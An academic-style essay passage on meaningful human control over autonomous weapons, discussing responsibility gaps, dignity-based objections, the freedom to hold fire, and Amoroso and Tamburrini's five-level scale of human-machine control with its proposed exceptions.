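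Wood is right that the lack of a supervisor need not hide who made the decision. The commander could have kept the weapon away from the school by confining it to the ridge, but gave it the whole valley, so investigators know whom to question. However, the grenade explodes seconds after the soldier last looked at the building, while the weapon struck three hours after launch. Wood accepts that a longer interval requires more extensive precautions. Without them, an inquiry will find that someone took a risk, perhaps without anyone knowing about the children.

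His standard for control is also very easy to meet. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it with criminal negligence. This standard helps to identify the culprit, but it does not protect the people below. Human control would have to meet a stricter standard to prevent such shots as well.

### When the state pays

Some writers propose strict liability, under which a state that uses an autonomous weapon would pay for all the harm the weapon does to civilians, whether or not any commander was at fault. The families in the village would not have to prove what the commander knew, and the government would have a financial reason to buy better weapons and use them more carefully.

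Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation and punishment are not interchangeable. State responsibility mainly repairs damage, whereas a court that convicts someone declares that the person's act was wrong and harmed the interests of the international community as a whole. The Nuremberg judges similarly held that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". A rich state could also treat compensation as a running cost of the war, and its officers would then have little to fear from launching carelessly.

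This is a convincing objection to replacing criminal trials with payments, but not to having both. Payments would reach the victims of honest mistakes, for whom a criminal court can do nothing. Without convicting anyone, a public inquiry could also tell relatives who made the decision and why, which is much of what Sparrow thinks they are owed.

### The operator as scapegoat

Another way to close the gap is to declare a particular person responsible whatever happens. Sparrow considers holding the commanding officer responsible in this way, but objects that the officer might be punished for things they could not control. He concludes that the weapons he has in mind will be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who is blamed.

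Junior staff may be more likely than officers to be blamed for failures they could not control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the system's reputation as the front of a car protects its passengers. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) applies the idea to drone swarms in disaster response and warns that blame tends to land on the operator nearest the system unless the organisation spells out who is accountable for what. Operators can remain formally responsible after losing any practical chance to interrupt the system or disagree with it.

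Suppose the brigade adds an operator with an abort button to the mission over the valley. The operator watches twelve weapons at once, on a screen that shows each radar as a dot and doesn't show buildings, and has four seconds between the alert and the impact. After the strike, the army can say that a human was in control and the inquiry can name the operator in its report, even though adding the operator made the children no safer.

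Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and that blaming someone without them is unfair and may fail in court. For the operator, this would mean a screen that shows the school, enough time and training to interpret the screen, and a working abort button. The operator should also be free to press it. If superiors punish every aborted strike, the operator has much less power to stop one than the equipment alone would allow. The operator must also have known beforehand that watching for schools was part of the job.

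If these things are missing, the blame should shift to whoever created the post or sent someone into it unprepared. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an airline pilot who cannot avoid a collision because the aircraft's systems don't allow it. The pilot may be responsible for skipping a check before take-off. If the pilot did every check properly, responsibility may lie with the designers or others who failed in their duties.

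These requirements are almost the same as those for the safeguard role. Generally, others can fairly blame a person for failing to stop an attack only if that person could have stopped it. A state therefore can't fill the responsibility role just by appointing someone to it.

### Ordinary weapons and long chains of command

Much of this could happen without an autonomous weapon. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, bombing through cloud, could hit a hospital by mistake. The pilot would have relied on the commander, the commander on the legal advisers, and the legal advisers on the analysts, who may have honestly misread a blurred photograph. Perhaps nobody knew the target was a hospital or intended to bomb one.

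Miller applies the idea of joint responsibility to such chains. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study video from a drone, their commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each of them is responsible for their own act and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. On this view, no one can escape moral responsibility by saying they did only a small part. The idea is less useful in a criminal court, where prosecutors still have to show what each defendant knew.

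Landmines are an older example. Sparrow suggests that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who is killed. Responsibility can also be in doubt when a person makes the final decision on a computer's advice. Sparrow asks whether a fighter pilot is still responsible for shooting down an aircraft that an AI system has wrongly marked as hostile. Wood goes further and argues that people who defer to a decision-support system can be less in control than a commander who sets careful limits on an autonomous weapon. He calls such software "will-offloading" when its users stop making the decision themselves.

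Autonomous weapons can still make the problem worse. In a chain of people, investigators can ask everyone what they believed and why, and they may find that an analyst ignored a warning. When a machine makes the last identification, investigators may have a record of what its sensors detected, but they have no belief or motive to examine. Frequency also matters, because Sparrow objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. A bombing error with no culprit may be an exception in a campaign where people check each target, but it could become normal if thousands of weapons choose targets that nobody has looked at.

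Keeping responsibility clear can, however, lead to more civilian deaths. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, insists that the moral burden must stay with the people who decide when and how to use force, but adds that refusing to use AI may also be culpable if it could reasonably have reduced civilian harm. Suppose an army must choose between an autonomous weapon that would kill five bystanders and an older one that would kill fifteen but leave no doubt about who was responsible. The army would find it hard to justify the older weapon to the families of the extra ten. It would do better to use the autonomous weapon and put someone in charge who has enough knowledge and control to be held responsible for the five deaths.

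## Human control and the decision to kill a person

The moral agency role is to decide that a particular person should die. An officer can answer for five deaths without having made that decision about any of the five people. Amoroso and Tamburrini extend the role to decisions affecting people's bodies and property. A moral agent is, roughly, someone who can understand moral reasons and choose whether to act on them. Heyns (2017) notes that a robot's "autonomy" is not comparable to the human autonomy that people often treat as the basis of free moral agency.

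*The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) observes that opponents of autonomous weapons increasingly rely on objections of this kind because better technology can't overcome them. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* calls it troubling to base the case against these weapons on the principle of distinction, since that suggests machines may kill soldiers freely as long as civilians are safe. It recommends arguing instead that only people should ever make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield.

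Anyone who argues that a human must make the decision to kill a person has to explain why it is wrong for a machine to do so even when it makes no mistakes. Suppose an enemy sentry is guarding a bridge at night, armed and awake, with no civilians for miles. A drone recognises his uniform and rifle and kills him. A human sniper could lawfully have killed him just as quickly, so those who object must identify something that the drone's attack denies him and the sniper's does not. Writers have proposed respect, human judgement and the chance of mercy.

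### Respect for the person attacked

The philosopher Thomas Nagel held that even in war, whatever people do to an enemy should be "aimed at him as a subject". It should express an attitude to that person and not just to the situation. Sparrow applied this to autonomous weapons, in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing an enemy is permissible only if the killing is compatible with respect for that enemy as a person.
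2. Respect requires somebody to acknowledge the features that make this person a legitimate target, and so to recognise that without them he would have a right not to be attacked.
3. When an autonomous weapon chooses the target, nobody does this.
4. The attack therefore wrongs the target, even if it is lawful.

On this version, the person in control must know enough about the sentry to understand why attacking him is permissible, and must order the attack for that reason, but doesn't have to pity him or know his name.

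Burri (2017), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, rejects the charge of disrespect. Burri argues that a robot that attacks a soldier because of its algorithms is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey is inconsiderate, since neither is capable of respect. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this reduces a decision about someone's life to checking whether the target is legitimate.

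Burri's comparison defeats the claim that a robot insults the person it kills, but Sparrow's objection can still be made against the commander who uses one. When Roman officials had prisoners executed by lions, they chose a method of killing that treated the prisoners with contempt, even though the lions felt none.

Sparrow recognised that moving the complaint to the commander creates a problem for the third premise. If the drone is only a tool, the officer who launches it is the one trying to kill the sentry, and that officer may well have acknowledged why enemy sentries are legitimate targets. Sparrow replied that what counts as respect depends partly on shared understandings. Mutilating a corpse, for example, causes no suffering, but almost everyone considers it seriously wrong because of what it expresses. Surveys find widespread revulsion at the idea of robots killing people, and Sparrow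 took this as evidence that sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt for the value of a life.

This preserves the conclusion but makes it depend on public opinion. If people came to see armed robots as they now see guided missiles, using one would no longer express contempt, so the duty to respect the enemy would no longer rule it out. People's revulsion is also a fairly weak reason to reject a weapon that might save lives.

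In principle, the argument from respect still applies even if machines come to obey the law better than soldiers do. But civilians are owed respect too. A published reply to Sparrow's *Robots and respect* concludes that if an army could permissibly send soldiers but expects machines to kill fewer civilians, sending the machines is consistent with respect. This is hard to deny, because a commander who sent soldiers to spare the sentry an insult, knowing that more villagers would probably die, would show the villagers very little respect.

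### A person reduced to data

The drone's software represents the sentry as a set of measurements that match a target profile. Some critics think this is what wrongs him. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that justice depends on human reason, so nobody can delegate it to an automated process. Heyns calls killing by such a process "death by algorithm". *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes a passage in which he says the victim becomes an object to be destroyed, with no way, "futile or not", of appealing to the enemy's humanity.

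Asaro and Heyns require different things of the person in control. For Asaro, someone must consider whether killing is justified in the particular case, which could happen a few minutes before the strike and out of the sentry's sight. For Heyns, the victim must be able to hope that somebody on the other side will respond to him as a human being. A person who approved the attack and then went off duty would not meet that requirement.

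MacIntosh (2017) reverses Asaro's argument, claiming that the ideals behind law and morality support handing enforcement to machines. On this view, people devote much of their moral and legal life to disciplining their own judgement, and a machine that applied the rules impartially would come closer to the rule of law than a tired or prejudiced official. Asaro could answer that rules never anticipate every case. *A case for "killer robots"* distinguishes two forms of that claim: either moral decisions cannot be reduced to rules at all, or the rules would be too complicated to write. It reports that Burri avoids the dispute by relying on her careful commander, who chooses a setting where the machine needs no sophisticated moral thought.

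A more damaging objection is that the law of war already treats soldiers as members of a category. A conscript in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting. A sniper who shoots a sentry because of his uniform is matching a person to a description, as an autonomous weapon would. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller, a professor of international law, says the law has a "machine logic" because it mostly sorts people by what others can see, such as a uniform or raised hands. He thinks this is deliberate, since soldiers under fire could not apply rules about each other's intentions.

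Asaro's appeal to justice therefore fits a court or a police force much better than a battlefield. A suspect is entitled to have someone consider what he personally has done, but the law of war doesn't give the sentry that right. A critic who thinks it should is asking for a change that would affect snipers as well as drones.

Greater accuracy would not weaken this version, because an accurate machine still treats its target as data. Koch, in *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics*, observes that a prohibition based on dignity doesn't depend on the state of technology. But Koch also points out that imprecise weapons have left many wounded soldiers to die slowly and in misery. If autonomous weapons killed instantly, they might be preferable on grounds of dignity.

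### The freedom to hold fire

While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell once had in his sights a half-dressed enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. He admitted he was a poor shot, but he also felt that a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such stories of soldiers who spared enemies they were entitled to kill.

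Shany and Shereshevsky, who are both lawyers, base their case for human control on soldiers' freedom not to attack. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the law at least as well as people do. They argue that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never oblige them to, so a soldier can normally refuse to shoot, out of pity, principle or even a whim. If a machine attacks every target it is allowed to attack, nobody makes that choice, and the permission becomes something close to a command.

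They connect this freedom with dignity through the idea that people should be able to shape their own lives. Soldiers keep some of their humanity by being able to step outside their role, and the people they aim at can hope that their fate is not already decided. The person in control must therefore be able to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement and decline to attack, not just decide beforehand to launch the weapon.

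The lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti defend a related view based on administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. An official with discretion must generally consider the case at hand rather than apply a fixed policy mechanically. They argue that exercising discretion in war is an obligation, so an officer who fired without thinking about the sentry would fail to meet it, even if they were free to hold fire. Shany and Shereshevsky require only that the officer have the choice, which is easier to satisfy than Lieblich and Benvenisti's obligation and less than the word "meaningful" suggests.

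The obvious objection is that the freedom to show mercy also allows cruelty. *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) argues that critics of these weapons imagine a soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and is never overcome by fear or anger. Psychological research suggests that no such soldier exists. Heller adds in the later article that sparing lawful targets can have unintended consequences that make war less humane overall. For example, the man who was spared while holding up his trousers may have shot somebody the next morning.

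Heller's underlying position is consequentialist. If autonomous weapons one day cause fewer civilian deaths and less unnecessary suffering than soldiers do, he wants armies to use them. He promises to join the campaign against them if they never do. He asks what moral objection could remain if the machine's unpredictable errors killed fewer civilians than a soldier's predictable ones. He would also remove people from decisions where they tend to overrule the machine when it is right.

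Shany and Shereshevsky reply that the value lies in the choice, not in how often people choose mercy. This protects their view against statistics about cruelty but makes it harder to accept. A drone could be programmed to spare one lawful target in twenty at random. The sentry would then have some reason to hope, and his fate would not be fixed in advance, but few people would feel that this restored his dignity, so unpredictability can't be what matters. Their argument needs someone who can respond to the sentry, so it relies on compassion more than they admit.

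A machine might also learn to hold fire for a reason. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, expects complex autonomous weapons to be able to refuse commands. By refusal he means rejecting or departing from an instruction in order to stay aligned with a higher goal, as a chatbot does when asked how to make mustard gas. A weapon could be programmed not to shoot people who are half-dressed and running away. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that such a weapon would weaken their argument from the permissive structure of the law. They are less sure how it would affect their argument about choice, since the program would still determine in advance whom the machine spares. They also see little sign that states plan to build one.

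Shany and Shereshevsky also make a concession that matters more in practice, which is that other considerations can override the freedom to hold fire, particularly if autonomous weapons dramatically outperform people and considerably reduce suffering. A state that wanted to use such weapons would have to show, ideally in its legal review, that the improvement made up for the loss of that freedom. This version of the argument for human control therefore holds when machines are slightly better than people, but perhaps not when they are much better. That seems more reasonable than an absolute rule, although they do not say how many lives the weapons would have to save.

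Turning the argument into law is also difficult. Shany and Shereshevsky find no explicit rule of humanitarian law that requires a person to make the decision. The Martens clause, a treaty provision more than a century old that appeals to "the laws of humanity", could be read to supply one. But they worry that states would reject this reading, and that military lawyers would answer with an equally broad reading of military necessity. They see a firmer basis in human rights law. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which then included Heyns and Shany, said that the right to life covers life with dignity. It also said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement unless they had established that using them would respect that right.

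Humanitarian law normally takes priority over human rights law on the battlefield because it is more specialised. Because humanitarian law does not address this question, Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that human rights law could take priority here, as some scholars say it does on privacy. They accept that states may not agree, and they would prefer a new rule written for the purpose.

### Is dignity the right concept?

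All of these arguments appeal to human dignity, and critics doubt that the concept can support them. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, describes dignity as an "integrative and open concept". The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, lists him among the critics of relying on dignity in this debate. An open concept is useful in a declaration of rights because people who otherwise disagree can accept it, but it is less useful for morally distinguishing killing by a drone from killing by a sniper, because each side can define it to fit its existing beliefs.

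Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, argues that asserting a threat to dignity begs the question unless someone identifies the feature of the weapon that creates the threat. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a property that is shared by all autonomous weapons, unique to them, and always inconsistent with dignity. A lack of respect doesn't obviously qualify, since a sniper can also fire without respect. Matching people to a description doesn't qualify either, because snipers do it too.

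Closer to Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* proposes consciousness as the relevant difference. It argues that machines may be able to value human life in some sense, but not as a conscious being can, and that people abhor the idea of a thing with no inner life deciding to kill someone who has one. Consciousness distinguishes the drone from the sniper but not from a landmine, unless a mine's fuse is too simple to count as deciding anything. This account would also remove the objection to a conscious robot, and most opponents of these weapons would surely want to keep that objection.

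The argument about holding fire depends least on the word "dignity". Someone who finds dignity hopelessly vague can still see that the sentry has a better chance of mercy if a person is able to show it. The argument from respect is more vulnerable to the charge of vagueness, because without an account of what people owe each other as persons, it amounts to little more than the observation that many people dislike the idea of killer robots.

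### Shells, mines and high-altitude bombs

A gunner who shells a wood because enemy infantry are hiding in it does not know who they are. A bomber crew flying at 10,000 metres may see a railway yard but not the men working there. A mine kills whoever treads on it, perhaps after the soldier who laid it has died. Armies have killed huge numbers of people in these ways without anyone considering them individually. If the sentry has a right to individual consideration, those people seem to have had one too.

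Supporters of the moral agency role therefore have to choose, and one option is to say that these older weapons also wrong their victims. This is plausible for mines, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because of what they do to civilians. Saying the same of artillery would mean condemning nearly every army that has fought in the last century. Sparrow noted that people already feel uneasy about anonymous killing at long range, but feeling uneasy about a practice is much weaker than prohibiting it.

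Alternatively, a human decision about a class of targets could be enough. The gunner's commander's decision to attack the infantry in that wood would then cover each of them. An officer who sends a drone to attack any armed soldier on the bridge between midnight and two has made the same kind of decision. If the first decision is acceptable, it is hard to see why the second isn't, so some autonomous weapons would meet the requirement for meaningful human control.

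Defenders of the argument from respect can resist this conclusion by appealing to convention, since people accept shells but are revolted by robots. But the objection then lasts only as long as the revulsion. The reply to Sparrow goes further and calls the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

One could instead use the argument about data to object to the machine but not to a shell, because a shell doesn't classify anyone and so no profile stands in for the victim. But by that reasoning, shelling the bridge blindly would be more respectful than sending a machine that first checks whether the person on it is a soldier. If the sentry's daughter had walked out to bring him food, she would be much safer with the machine.

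The freedom to hold fire is a better standard because it comes in degrees. The gunner can refuse until the shell leaves the barrel, and it lands within a minute or so. Once a mine is in the ground, nobody can spare the person who steps on it. An autonomous drone that searches for hours falls between the two, and becomes worse the longer it flies unsupervised. This standard can therefore apply to every weapon without condemning artillery, but it doesn't draw a sharp line between autonomous weapons and the rest. Lack of information is also a problem, because a gunner who can't see the wood can't notice a man holding up his trousers.

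The best way to apply the moral agency role to all weapons is probably to accept decisions about classes of people and judge how good those decisions are. An order to attack the soldiers holding one bridge tonight rests on reasons that apply to nearly everyone it will kill. An order to attack all fighters in a province for a month does not, because it also covers cooks, deserters and people home on leave, some of whom will no longer be lawful targets. The same test applies whether the officer carries out the order with drones or with mines. Opponents of autonomous weapons who accept this test can no longer say that a machine must never choose which person dies, because under the narrower order a drone might pick one sentry and leave another.

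### What counts as deciding

Even when a decision covers a class, a person has to make it, and a signature is poor evidence that someone did. Shany and Shereshevsky set a low bar by holding that a person exercises agency if they are formally able to refuse. On their view, a soldier who defers to a decision-support system has chosen to defer, since they could have done otherwise. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* likewise holds that people who act on such a system's output maintain respect for those affected.

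Shany and Shereshevsky support the low bar by noting that courts convict soldiers who acted under severe pressure from comrades and superiors. If such pressure doesn't destroy agency, they reason, neither does a tendency to trust computers. But courts also ask what the accused knew. Someone who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on is formally free not to press it, and so passes the test, but doesn't know that pressing it will kill someone. Nobody can decide to kill a particular person or group without knowing that pressing the button will do that.

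Better evidence of moral agency would come from how the officer dealt with lawful targets, because moral agency concerns whether to kill someone whom the law allows the officer to kill. Adding a few mistaken names to a list to see whether the officer catches them would test only the safeguard role. An investigator could ask what the officer knew about the target beyond a name and a score, and whether the officer could explain the decision without repeating the software's recommendation. The investigator could also find out whether any officer in the post had ever let a lawful target go, and what had happened to that officer's career. A record with no refusals wouldn't prove that the officer failed to think, since every attack might have seemed necessary. It would be much more suspicious if the rules punished refusal or the screen showed no information that might lead an officer to refuse.

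An officer might receive a list of forty enemy fighters, with a name and a score for each, and sign it. In one respect this is more personal than shelling a wood, because each target has a name. By Shany and Shereshevsky's standard, the officer exercised agency if they could have crossed a name off. On Sparrow's argument, the officer would also have to know why each person was on the list. Signing without looking into the names and scores doesn't show that the officer knew this, and it doesn't answer the complaint about reducing people to data. The time spent on each name also matters.

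If the strikes came on Thursday, even an officer who had read every file carefully would have decided who might be killed without knowing what any of them would be doing at the time. The soldier Orwell spared could have been on a list like this, and a conscientious officer might have approved his name. Orwell held fire because of something he saw just before he would have fired, so approving a list can't replace having someone watch when the weapon is about to strike, free to call it off.

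## How selection and engagement are divided between human and machine

An officer can call off an attack at the last moment only if the weapon's designers have left a way to do so. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini described a scale of five ways to divide the critical functions between people and software. They took the scale from Sharkey and slightly reworded its last two levels.

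### Five levels of control

- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack. An operator works at L1 when holding a laser on an enemy lorry so that a Brimstone missile can fly to the marked spot.
- L2: software suggests several targets and a person chooses which to attack. An officer works at L2 when picking two buildings to bomb from a list of five that a decision-support system has drawn up.
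- L3: software selects a target, but the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. The Super aEgis II, a fixed gun turret for watching South Korea's border with the North, works at L3 if it finds an intruder and waits for permission to fire.
- L4: software selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can override it. A warship's Phalanx gun works at L4 when it shoots at incoming missiles and an officer stands ready to stop it.
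- L5: software selects and attacks targets by itself, following goals that people set during planning or at activation. The Harpy NG, a version of the radar-hunting Harpy, works at L5.

The levels describe how people use a weapon, so one weapon can work at several of them. A Brimstone that follows an operator's laser is at L1, but one that searches an area for its own target is at L5. The Super aEgis II can reportedly also fire without permission, which would put it at L5, or at L4 if someone were watching and could stop it.

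At both L3 and L4, one person can prevent an attack. If that person doesn't respond, for example because they have fainted or the radio has failed, the weapon holds its fire at L3 and attacks at L4.

The line between L2 and L3 is harder to draw. An officer who picks from five buildings listed by the software is working at L2, and one who can only approve or reject a single building is working at L3. A list of five with one building highlighted is formally L2, but if officers pick the highlighted building ninety-nine times in a hundred, they are approving the software's choice, as they would at L3.

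The scale measures who does the work, not how well they do it. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot bombs a building through cloud. Because people selected the building, the strike could count as L1 even if nobody has looked at it for a day. An operator who approves a machine's choice at L3 while watching live video may know far more about the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also ask for training and for software that users can understand, but they consider the division of the critical functions the most important question.

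### One level for every weapon

Scholars, states and campaigners have often looked for a single policy for every weapon and every use. Amoroso and Tamburrini examine three such policies, each of which fails for a different kind of weapon.

Under a policy of "boxed autonomy", people decide in advance what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and then leave it to work alone at L5. The Dutch government has defended a version of this, in which commanders exercise control when they plan the mission. The policy works fairly well for deliberate targeting, because staff know where the targets are and can study what surrounds them. It fails for dynamic targeting, because staff cannot judge the danger to people around a target they have not found. Even well-chosen limits can go out of date if civilians enter the area or the enemy does something unexpected. The state still owes those civilians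 a duty of care, but nobody acting for it can intervene once the weapon is flying.

"Denied autonomy" is the opposite extreme, under which software may only advise. This keeps a person in all three roles, but it would stop Phalanx, Iron Dome and Germany's Mantis from working as intended. Amoroso and Tamburrini see little wrong with such weapons. They borrow a description from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose strict conditions Horowitz and Scharre criticised, and which calls them SARMO weapons, short for "Sense and React to Military Objects". These weapons repeat a small set of actions from a fixed base or a ship, in uncluttered surroundings where the risk to civilians is very low. People watch them constantly and can shut them down quickly.

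"Supervised autonomy" would allow these defensive weapons, because it requires only that a supervisor have a veto, as at L4. If adopted as a general rule, it would also allow offensive weapons, which armed forces have good reason to keep making faster. If a weapon takes half a second to find a target and fire, its supervisor has no time to use the veto. Automation bias makes this worse, because people are especially prone to trust a machine when their only task is to overrule it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject L3 as a general rule for a similar reason, since the operator only accepts or refuses what the machine proposes.

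Amoroso and Tamburrini want the level of human control to vary by weapon, under rules that states agree on together. If each state instead reviewed its own weapons and only shared good practice with the others, a government could lower the level for its own weapons when a war is going badly.

### A default rule with exceptions

Their procedure starts from the facts of a particular use:

1. State what the mission is. The weapon may be defending or attacking, and staff may have chosen its targets in advance or expect them to turn up. It may strike people, objects with people inside, or empty objects.
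2. State where it takes place. This includes how quickly the situation can change, whether civilians or friendly troops are present, and whether the enemy has autonomous machines that might react to the weapon.
3. State how the weapon works. Weapons are harder to predict and control if they learn their behaviour from data, coordinate in a swarm or loiter in search of targets.
4. Apply L1 or L2, unless states have agreed on an exception for this type of weapon and this use.
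5. If there is an exception, apply the level it specifies. That level must keep a person in the safeguard, responsibility and moral agency roles.

An exception takes the form of an if-then rule. For example, if a weapon only shoots down incoming missiles, and does so from a ship in open water, then a supervisor with a veto is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini call these "bridge rules", because they connect general principles to particular weapons. Across their papers they suggest four:

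- L4 for purely defensive weapons that attack objects, such as Phalanx and Iron Dome. This also covers active protection systems on vehicles, except where there are many civilians.
- L3 for deliberate targeting. People have already chosen the target during planning, so the operator needs only to confirm that nothing has changed that would make the attack unlawful.
- L3 for attacks on people, or on objects with people inside, in "structured" settings without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. The operator can then check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering.
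- L3 where poor communications make L1 and L2 impracticable, but only for deliberate targeting or in fully structured settings.

A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm is a reason to prefer L1 or L2. L5 is incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on time and space are so tight that every targeting decision can reliably count as a person's own.

Small changes of wording can decide whether a weapon qualifies for L4. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini allowed L4 for weapons with "exclusively defensive functions", which could include a gun turret that shoots at people crossing a border. Another of their exceptions already required approval before a weapon fires at people, so the two rules could conflict. In 2020 they removed the conflict by adding that the weapon must attack objects.

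The default matters most when states disagree. Suppose an army develops a new kind of drone swarm and says that a supervisor with a veto is enough to control it, while other governments doubt this. The army could go ahead if there were no default, but the default keeps the swarm at L1 or L2 until the army persuades the others. It seems right that the army should have to persuade them, because only the army has the test results.

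But Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on exceptions by consensus, which gives every government a veto. A government that supplies rockets to one side in a war would have a motive to block an exception for Iron Dome. Until states agreed on that exception, the default would also forbid Phalanx from operating at L4, as Phalanx has done for decades. Negotiators could avoid this by adopting the exceptions for defensive weapons together with the rule. For later weapons, agreement by a large majority might be more practical, though a state that had voted against an exception would then have to accept it.

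### Six weapons under the rule

In the table, "stated" marks a verdict that Amoroso and Tamburrini give themselves, and "inferred" marks one that follows from their rules.

| Weapon and use | Facts that matter | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx or Iron Dome, shooting down missiles or rockets | Defensive; attacks objects; repeats a few fixed actions | Acceptable at L4 | Stated |
| Harpy NG, searching for radars | Offensive; loiters for hours while its surroundings change | Unacceptable at L5; needs L1 or L2 | Stated |
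| Super aEgis II, guarding a border zone | Attacks people; works in a closed area | Acceptable at L3 | Stated |
| Salvo of homing munitions, fired at a line of tanks | A person has identified the whole line | Acceptable; counts as L1 | Stated |
| Brimstone, searching an area | Offensive; the missile picks the target | Unacceptable at L5, though a borderline case | Stated |
| Bomb, aimed with a decision-support system | Software proposes targets; people choose or approve | Acceptable at L2; needs an exception at L3 | Inferred |

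The salvo and the Brimstone get opposite verdicts, although software decides in both cases which tank a given missile hits. The munitions in the salvo coordinate so that no two strike the same tank, but a person has chosen every tank by ordering the destruction of that specific line of tanks. With the Brimstone, the operator marks out an area and must believe there are tanks inside, since the missile cannot loiter and would be wasted if there were none. Nobody has chosen any particular tank, and Amoroso and Tamburrini see this as a missing link between the operator's decision and the target.

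The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Suppose a scout is watching a patch of desert two hundred metres wide that contains only six tanks, and a Brimstone arrives thirty seconds later to search it. The operator knows as much about what the missile will hit as if the tanks were standing in a line. This seems to fit the allowance for L5 under very tight limits. If nobody has looked at the patch since yesterday, its small size is much less reassuring. It would be better to judge such cases by who has seen the area, and how recently, than by whether the missile or a person picks the tank.

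The operator's approval matters for the Super aEgis II because a closed border zone can still contain people who must not be shot. A soldier crossing it to defect could trigger the same alarm as one who is attacking. At L4, the turret would fire unless someone noticed the difference and stopped it in time.

The bomb is harder to classify. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe L2 as the level at which software acts as an adviser, which fits an officer choosing from a list. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) points out that autonomous weapons work only during a mission, whereas decision-support systems can contribute at several stages of targeting. It adds that the distinction can blur in practice, depending on how armed forces use the systems.

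This is a problem for the exception for deliberate targeting, which allows L3 because people have already chosen the target. Suppose software proposed a building during planning and an officer approved it. On the day of the strike, another program checks the building against new images and the pilot approves the attack. The officer and the pilot have both given approval, but neither chose the target. The exception should therefore apply only if a person originally selected the building at L1 or L2.

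The levels also don't cover software that helps with other parts of an attack. If a program only estimates how many people a bomb will kill, the strike can still count as L1, even though a bad estimate could lead a commander to approve a disproportionate attack.

### Jamming and drones that guide themselves

Once a weapon loses radio contact, its supervisor can no longer approve its actions or stop it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that military robots are vulnerable if they depend on a constant, high-bandwidth connection, because an enemy will try to disrupt it. Citing Baltzer and colleagues' 2025 paper on surveillance swarms, they add that meaningful human control may be impossible where people cannot stay continuously involved.

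Amoroso and Tamburrini allow L3 when communications are poor, because approving a target takes less data than searching for one. Ten minutes of video at two megabits per second comes to 150 megabytes, while a photograph of one possible target might take 0.2 megabytes. But five photographs would take only one megabyte, and the operator could then choose between five targets at L2. Since photographs can replace video, a weak link is a poor reason to take the choice of target away from the operator. Photographs do go out of date, so the operator would need another one shortly before impact to see whether the soldiers in the first have put up their hands.

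If a jammer cuts the link completely, an L3 weapon has to hold its fire, while an L4 weapon carries on without its supervisor, which in practice makes it an L5 weapon. L3 is therefore much safer for bystanders, but armed forces want weapons that keep working, and an enemy can disable an L3 weapon with a jammer.

Both armies in Ukraine jam each other's drones. In response, some drones there now carry software that keeps them on a target over the last stretch of flight, after the pilot loses the video feed. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, calls this "last mile targeting" and distinguishes it from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement.

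The separation makes sense if the pilot has marked a particular tank and the software only follows it. Amoroso and Tamburrini assign munitions that lock on to a preselected target to L1, and this drone does the same thing. The pilot can no longer call off the attack, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers the last 500 metres in about eighteen seconds, no longer than many artillery shells are in flight. If the link fails five kilometres out, however, the drone flies unsupervised for three minutes, long enough for the crew to climb out and surrender or for a family to take shelter beside the tank.

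The problem is more serious if the drone loses the tank behind a barn and attacks the next vehicle that looks similar. Nobody chose that vehicle, so the drone is now operating at L5. The same drone could instead break off when it loses its target, if its makers programmed it to. Anyone reviewing such a weapon should test it with the link cut and the target out of sight.

### Three rival approaches

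Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would have barred the brigade from launching the Harpy at L5 in the strike that killed twenty children beside a radar. A person would have had to select the schoolyard radar before the weapon could attack it.

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that policies on human control are too vague about what the people are there to do. She wants every policy to specify the purpose of involving people, the type of involvement, and its "target", meaning what the policy is supposed to govern rather than what a weapon attacks (PRIO, 2025). Without these distinctions, policies may remain "aspirational rather than actionable".

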